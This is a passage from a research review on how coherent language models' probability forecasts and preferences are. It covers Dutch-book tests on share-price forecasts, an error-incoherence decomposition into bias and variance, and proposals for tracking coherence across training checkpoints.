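Andrews and Sarkar ran a more complete test of beliefs. They asked 15 models to forecast share prices and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers. They gave each model a share's returns over the previous 60 days, divided by their standard deviation, and asked about the next day's return. They split possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1, and asked about all 14 combinations of ranges that were neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a separate conversation.

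In one case, the model gave a 40.00% chance to a return between −1 and 0, a 38.33% chance to a return between 0 and 1, and an 81.67% chance to a return between −1 and 1. The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 81.67%, but they add up to only 78.33%. A bettor can buy a third of a unit of each of the first two bets and sell a third of a unit of the last. Whatever happens, the bets he bought pay exactly what he owes on the one he sold. He keeps a third of the difference in price, or

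(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833)/3 = 0.0111

per unit staked. The nearest coherent answers are about 41.1%, 39.4% and 80.6%, so each of the three has to move by about 1.1 percentage points.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A forecaster who gave an event and its opposite a 70% chance each would allow a guaranteed profit of 0.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B's small inconsistencies were about 40 times larger than rounding could explain.

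More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from measuring accuracy by the average squared error of the forecasts. By that measure, giving 70% to both an event and its opposite scores worse than giving 50% to both, whether or not the event happens. Andrews and Sarkar could confidently separate 101 of the 105 pairs of models by coherence, but only 32 by accuracy.

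More capable models were not always more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was more coherent on this test than much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings, so some of the difference may come from how much the models reasoned before answering.

In further tests, GPT-OSS-120B's coherence depended on which events it was asked about together. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence, and asking about an event and its opposite together also helped. Asking about two less closely related events together made the answers less coherent than asking about each one alone.

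More complicated questions also led to more contradictions. When the researchers asked about two shares separately and then about combinations of the two, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024, more than the model's usual total. In another test with a fixed number of questions, the profit was higher when the events were more closely linked, so having more answers to compare doesn't fully explain the rise.

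Irrelevant remarks, such as ones about the user's morning coffee or a phone battery at 70%, could raise the profit by a factor of ten. Two of the most harmful were that the user felt optimistic and that the user had a gut feeling the probability was around 70%. Mentioning 70% may have pulled unrelated answers toward it. Suppose a model would give an event a 30% chance and its opposite 70%, but moves each answer a tenth of the way toward 70%. It will then give 34% and 70%, which allows a guaranteed profit of 0.02.

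Useful information didn't always help. Telling the model how often past returns had landed in each range made its answers more coherent, but telling it to count the returns itself and adjust the result made its answers much less coherent. Adding a relevant news headline also increased the contradictions. A test that uses a single prompt could therefore give a very different result from the prompts of ordinary users.

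### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time, so averaging its answers removed little of the incoherence among its probabilities.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure something different. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and divide its error into two parts:

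error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0%, and one whose errors are entirely random scores 100%.

This measure is largely separate from the VNM axioms. Mr S., whose preferences are circular, would have no variance if he always made the same choice from each pair. An agent that is indifferent between two routes might switch between them from day to day and still be coherent. The measure also requires a correct answer or a desired result, and a test of preferences doesn't.

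Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions. When a model happened to reason for longer on the same question, its error-incoherence was also higher, although its accuracy was similar. Error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

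The rise in error-incoherence on hard questions may come partly from how it is defined. Suppose a model writes code that passes a test on half of its attempts, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. The total error is 0.5, with 0.25 from bias and 0.25 from variance, so error-incoherence is 50%. If the model improves and passes 90% of the time, its error falls to 0.1, but 0.09 of that is variance, so error-incoherence rises to 90%. For a single test scored this way, error-incoherence equals the success rate. Larger models improved fastest on the hardest questions, so some of the increase in error-incoherence could reflect higher success rates.

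These findings are compatible with those of Tak and colleagues, who found that reasoning made models more coherent. Tak and colleagues compared a model's answers with and without reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues mainly compared long and short reasoning in models that always reasoned. When Hägele and colleagues deliberately gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell a little. Extra reasoning can therefore help a model even if long reasoning is often a sign of difficulty.

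### What comparisons between models can show

None of these results measure how fast training makes preferences coherent. Comparing a small model that has many preference cycles with a large one that has few shows that coherence is associated with capability, but not how many training updates it took to remove the cycles, or whether the small model would ever lose its own with more training. The models also differ in data, size and later training, any of which could affect coherence.

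The comparisons don't show that exploitation was the cause either. A model that misreads fewer descriptions will make fewer choices that form accidental cycles, even if nobody has penalized it for them. It may also have learned common rankings from human writing, in which people usually prefer more money to less. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suggest overlapping training data as the reason. Losses from incoherent choices would not by themselves explain this similarity, because the axioms permit many different utilities.

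Measuring how fast coherence changes would require testing the same model repeatedly during training, and nobody appears to have published such a series for the VNM axioms. Song and colleagues came closest by comparing the original Llama models with further-trained versions, but they had only two points for each model. Even the direction of change is uncertain, because a model with no preferences could pass their tests. Chandak and colleagues checked the consistency of beliefs, but they also compared only the beginning and end of training.

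Related work shows that a longer series of checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, is possible. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) follows OLMo-3 7B over 85 checkpoints and measures how many of the model's own judgments flip from one to the next. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) uses 105 checkpoints to test whether a fact a model learns in one task becomes available in others at the same time. Most of these checkpoints are about 14,000 training steps apart, so a change that took only 1,000 steps would look sudden.

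Researchers could ask every checkpoint to compare the same pairs of events and see when the cycles disappear. To test whether losses made them disappear, they would also have to train two copies of a model, regularly making one of them offers that exploit its inconsistencies. If the losses matter, that copy should become coherent sooner, and more frequent offers should speed this up further.
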